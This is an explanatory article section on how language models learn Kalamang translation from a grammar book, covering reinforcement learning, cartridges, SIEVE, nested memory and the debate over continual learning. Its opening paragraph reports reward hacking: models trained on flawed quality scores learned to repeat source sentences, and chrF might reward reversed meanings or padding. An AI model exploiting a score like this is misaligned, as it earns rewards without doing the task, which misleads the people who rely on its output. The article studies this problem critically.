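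A model can also learn to exploit a score's weaknesses during training. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards from programs that estimate a translation's quality without a reference. One of these programs rated a Korean translation above a Chinese one when the task was to translate into Chinese, and some models trained on such scores ended up repeating the source sentence. Repeating the source wouldn't score well on chrF, which compares the answer with a real translation. But chrF takes off few points when an answer swaps the dog and the fish, so training could strongly reinforce a reversed meaning if the other answers in the group scored lower. Because chrF also takes off more points for missing text than for extra text, the model might learn to write answers that are too long.

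The researchers did no human evaluation. They print two Kalamang sentences with their English translations, and the model trained with reinforcement learning does better on both. For 'Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold', it wrote 'Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold', while the supervised model wrote 'Rustam wants to wash his hands.' Two chosen examples can't show how often the higher score reflects a better translation. This is worth checking because in *Reasoning over Grammar*, after one Gemma 4 model learned to write analyses of Xibe, its chrF score rose from 16.1 to 24.5, but another language model's rating of whether the meaning was right fell from 40.0 to 24.0 out of 100.

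Both of Šnajdr and colleagues' models are small. Even after training, the better one scores more than 20 points below Tanzer and Gemini 1.5 Pro when translating into Kalamang, though both of those had much more of the documentation. Larger models may already do much of what this training teaches, and so would gain less from it. They might also produce correct grammatical analyses often enough for reinforcement learning to build on, which the small models apparently could not.

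## Storing the book in the model instead of the prompt

Šnajdr and colleagues taught a model to use its prompt better, but the model still needed the prompt for every sentence and retained nothing from it afterwards. Translating the benchmark's 50 Kalamang sentences into English one at a time, with all 484,000 tokens in each prompt, means processing about 24 million tokens to produce a page or two of text.

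Keeping the book in the prompt takes a lot of memory. For each token in the prompt, a model computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers. It uses the keys to determine which tokens matter for the next word, and the values to draw information from them. It stores both in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. A provider can save this cache and reload it later instead of processing the book again, but the cache still takes up scarce memory while the model answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a single high-end Nvidia processor running an 8-billion-weight Llama model can generate about 10,000 tokens a second for users with prompts of 1,024 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the Kalamang book, that falls to about 130 tokens a second.

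### A small trained memory

Eyuboglu and colleagues replace the cache with a much smaller one, which they call a cartridge. It has the same format, so the model treats it like the beginning of a prompt, but its numbers don't correspond to any particular text. Training sets these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed, so the method falls between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

The simplest way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the document word by word and adjust the cartridge whenever it is wrong. The team tried this on a long financial report. The model could then complete almost any passage from memory, but it answered other kinds of questions badly. They got much better results by having the model quiz itself:

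1. A program picks a random excerpt of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the book and labels it as part of a Kalamang grammar.
2. It asks the model to start a conversation about the excerpt. There are five kinds of instruction, which include requesting a summary, asking a factual question and thinking of a practical use for the information.
3. The model writes a question or request, and a second copy of the model, which also has the excerpt, answers it.
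4. The program takes the excerpt away, loads the cartridge and adjusts it until the model predicts the conversation much as it did with the excerpt in view.

The last step is called context distillation. At each point in the conversation, the program compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of token w when the model has the excerpt, and q(w) is its probability when the model has only the cartridge. The sum runs over all possible tokens, and D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the conversation so far is "The Kalamang word for 'dog' is", and the model with the excerpt gives *bal* a probability of 90 per cent. If the model with the untrained cartridge gives it 1 per cent, D is about 3.8, counting all other words as one. If training raises that to 80 per cent, D falls to about 0.04. This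 comparison provides more information for training than the written answer alone, because it includes the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on Kalamang, using the comparison added more than 8 chrF points over ordinary training on the same conversations. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one added 7.9 points.

The team tested translation only from Kalamang into English. The cartridge, for Llama 3.1 8B, took up 0.54 GB.

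| Model | Material | chrF into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First 130,000 tokens of the book in the prompt | About 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cartridge trained on the whole book | 36.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Whole book in the prompt | 36.3 |

The first score follows from the paper's statement that the cartridge did 11.0 points better. It is a weak baseline because the beginning of a reference grammar mostly covers sounds and the language's setting. The cartridge also matched the same Llama model given the team's standard prompt, which contained an extract and sentence pairs. This is a better result than it may look, because the cartridge was apparently trained on the textbook and its word list without the separate sentence pairs, and similar pairs had raised Gemini's score by several points.

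The comparison with Llama 4 Scout is less informative. A model with 8 billion weights came within 0.2 points of Scout, which has 109 billion, but Scout's score of 36.3 is exactly the one Meta published. If Eyuboglu and colleagues took it from there, the prompts and test procedures may have differed between the two models. Scout also used the book poorly, scoring about 10 points below Meta's Maverick.

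Llama 3.1 8B can't fit the whole book in its prompt, so nobody can measure directly how much memory the cartridge saves. In another of the team's tests, a prompt of about 100,000 tokens took a small Llama model roughly 13 GB of memory. At that rate, the whole Kalamang book would need more than 60 GB, over a hundred times as much as the cartridge. The team emphasises that cartridges use 38.6 times less memory and produce 26.4 times more text per second, but these figures are averages over several documents and compare cartridges with prompts of equal quality.

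Training takes about half an hour on eight high-end processors, so it is worthwhile only if people will use the same document many times. It seems to do little damage to the model's other knowledge. With the largest cartridges, accuracy on a general-knowledge exam stayed at about 54 per cent. When the team instead stored documents in a set of added weights, a common form of fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 45 per cent as that set grew.

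Eyuboglu and colleagues don't separate Visser's explanations from her example sentences. Their excerpts come from random places in the book and usually contain both, so a score of 36.1 could come from rules, from examples or from a better-stored word list. The excerpts also limit which parts of the book the model can connect, because even the longest covers less than five pages. The model will often see the section on *=at* together with that section's own examples, but never with 'The dog has bitten the fish', which appears almost 150 pages earlier. Training one cartridge on the examples and another on the explanations would be easy, and would show whether training helps a model use explanations that it can't use in a prompt.

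### Turning the book into practice questions

Asawa and colleagues' method, SIEVE, changes the model's weights, so there is nothing to load afterwards. Its training material also starts from three sample questions that show the kind of task the model will be given, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues' instructions never mention translation.

A model first splits the text into units, each holding one rule, fact, definition or example that makes sense without the others. For Kalamang, the units include groups of word translations, single grammar rules and example sentences. The researchers don't print any, so as not to leak the benchmark, but a few invented ones show how the next steps work:

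- *Bal* means 'dog', *sor* means 'fish' and *koraru* means 'bite'.
- The object takes *=at*.
- The verb comes last.

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, picks a few units that might apply together. Asawa and colleagues use a base model for this because models trained to follow instructions kept picking almost the same units. An instruction-following model then writes a question that needs those units, such as a request to translate *Bal sorat koraru*, and answers it with the units in its prompt. Finally, context distillation trains the model to answer the same way without the units in the prompt.

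SIEVE normally checks whether the question needs each unit. The researchers skipped this step for Kalamang, arguing that a model with no prior knowledge of the language can only use what the selected units contain. That restriction keeps irrelevant material out but doesn't guarantee that the Kalamang is correct. If the model overlooked the rule about *=at*, it might write *Bal sor koraru* and still translate it as 'The dog bites the fish'. Training on many such pairs would teach it to understand incorrect Kalamang. This matters less for translation into English, the only direction the researchers tested, than it would for translation into Kalamang.

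After training on 16,000 practice questions, Qwen3-8B scored 24.48 on chrF with nothing from the book in its prompt, up from 15.88 before. When Asawa and colleagues ran the cartridge method themselves, it scored 19.10.

That last figure is far below the 36.1 that Eyuboglu and colleagues reported, but the two experiments share little besides the test. Asawa and colleagues used a different model, replaced the whole book with the 50,000-token extract and sentence pairs, and trained the cartridge on only as much data as SIEVE had. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges kept improving with more training. SIEVE did better with this model and this amount of training, but that doesn't show it would beat a fully trained cartridge.

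It is unclear how SIEVE compares with putting the text in the prompt. Asawa and colleagues plot that baseline on a chart without stating the score. They write in one place that SIEVE can match it with 16,000 questions, and in another that both SIEVE and the cartridge fall short of it. Both could be loosely true if the gap is small. The baseline was at a disadvantage because the text was longer than Qwen3-8B's normal context window, which the researchers had to extend. They also turned off the model's written reasoning. Šnajdr and colleagues' smaller Qwen model scored 38.4 translating in the same direction when given selected dictionary entries and sentences, so storing the material in the weights still seems much less effective than looking up the right parts of it.

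SIEVE's units would make it easy to train one model on the rules and another on the example sentences. Asawa and colleagues trained only on the mixture, and the 8.6 points could easily come from vocabulary alone.

Their other results give better evidence that a model can store rules and use them. In one task, a model has to work out the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, such as 15 per cent off books for teachers, with no example baskets to copy from. After SIEVE training, Qwen3-8B got 36 per cent of the prices exactly right without seeing the rules, which is more than it got right with all the rules in its prompt. Accuracy was only 30 per cent when the practice answers came from a model that had all 30 rules in its prompt instead of just the relevant ones, so selecting the right rules helped, as it did in the Zhuang experiments. The method didn't work for Llama 3.1 8B, which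 scored 4.5 per cent with the rules in its prompt and 3.4 per cent after training. The practice answers come from the model itself, so a model that can't apply the rules in its prompt ends up training on bad answers.

### Kalamang and Manchu in sequence

A person who learns Manchu after Kalamang doesn't usually forget Kalamang, but neural networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Storing each document in its own cartridge avoids this, but the cartridges then have to be combined. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined cartridges for two companies' financial reports and found that the model could answer questions about both. *Cartridges at Scale*, a later paper, reports that simply mixing separately trained cartridges lowers performance to near chance, so the method may need special training before it works for a larger collection.

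*Nested Learning* (2025) tested sequential learning by combining the Kalamang benchmark with Pei and colleagues' Manchu material. Models had to translate both languages into English. In one version, a model learned and translated each language separately. In the other, it went through the material for both languages in sequence before translating.

Their own model, Hope, is designed to keep more of what it reads. Unlike in an ordinary model, some blocks of its weights change during reading, each at a different rate. The fast ones adapt to the latest text, while the slow ones retain older material longer. For this test, they built Hope from existing Llama 3 models and trained it further on 15 billion tokens. They compared versions with one, two and three additional levels of memory against an ordinary model given the same further training, which used its prompt in the usual way.

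When the models learned each language separately, all versions of Hope did as well as the ordinary model or better. When they learned the languages one after the other, the ordinary model's scores dropped sharply, almost to what it could do from its original training. Hope did better with each added level, and the version with three nearly matched the scores the ordinary model had achieved on the languages separately. These results appear only as points on a chart of chrF for Manchu against chrF for Kalamang.

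Text in a prompt doesn't fade like a memory, so the ordinary model's collapse needs another explanation. The Kalamang text may no longer have fitted into the context window once the Manchu text was added, or the model may have had trouble finding what it needed in so much material. A longer window would solve only the first problem. The test covers two languages in one continuous run, so it doesn't show whether Hope would remember Kalamang a month later. The researchers write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They also don't test explanations and examples separately, so it is unknown which of them remained in Hope's memory.

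### Written notes and learning on the job

People in AI disagree about whether a sufficiently long prompt could make this kind of storage unnecessary. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that no prompt can replace learning from experience. A child learns the saxophone, he writes, by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. If each child got only one attempt, and the teacher wrote down what went wrong for the next child to read, none of them would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel thinks that people who keep rewriting a model's instructions are in that teacher's position. He rated models five out of ten on language tasks in his own work, which he found impressive, but he had no way to help them improve as an employee would. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context,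 examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

The argument holds even if the notes are good. A musician who has practised for years can't write down everything she has learned, and a beginner couldn't use it if she did. In a post on training models while they read, NVIDIA similarly points out that people forget what a lecturer said in their first class on a subject, but the class still helps them understand new material years later. The advantage of a long prompt is that it preserves every word.

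In February 2026, Patel put the objection to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His example was a video editor who spends six months learning what a client likes. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Amodei replied that learning on the job may not be a separate problem, because general ability from training on text, further ability from reinforcement learning and a million-token prompt might together be enough. He accepted that people learn from far fewer words than the trillions of tokens models train on. But he said that, once trained, a model is "very good at learning and adapting within that context" (transcript reposted by The Indie Feed, 2026).

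On this view, a trained model is less like the child in the saxophone example, who has never held an instrument, than like a professional who knows dozens of instruments and has just received a new one with a manual. She might play it quite well after reading the manual. Training has already supplied the model's years of practice, so the prompt only has to supply what is specific to the job. A million tokens would hold Visser's book twice, which is more than most employees read about their work in six months. According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei places learning from a prompt somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

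The Kalamang results support both sides. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as Tanzer at translating into Kalamang. Patel's analogy suggests the model should have done much worse, since it began every sentence with only written material. Translating between written languages may be more like following a manual than playing the saxophone is, because a translator can look up most of what they need.

But Tanzer was still a beginner when he finished. He would presumably have kept improving with practice, while the model would translate its thousandth sentence no better than its first. Patel's notes explain what to do differently, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made little use of explanations. The translated sentences helped it most, and they are closer to recordings of someone playing the piece. A longer prompt also isn't always better. Simran Arora, who co-wrote the cartridge paper, told Stanford HAI that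 both the performance and the efficiency of current systems "degrade as context grows".

Cartridges and SIEVE don't settle the dispute, because in both methods the model learns to imitate its own answers to prompts containing the right passage. This can preserve what the model already does with the text, and on the discount rules it even produced better results than a prompt full of irrelevant rules. But neither method corrects the model's wrong translations, and Patel's claim is about that kind of correction. To test it, a Kalamang speaker would need to correct a few hundred of a model's translations. One copy of the model would then get the corrections in its prompt, and another would train on them. If both did equally well on new sentences, long prompts would look like a reasonable substitute for practice, at least in translation.

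Patel expects models to get better at learning on the job gradually. In a later passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares this kind of learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 made possible in 2020 and researchers have been improving ever since. He expected that within about a year laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. But he thought models might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.
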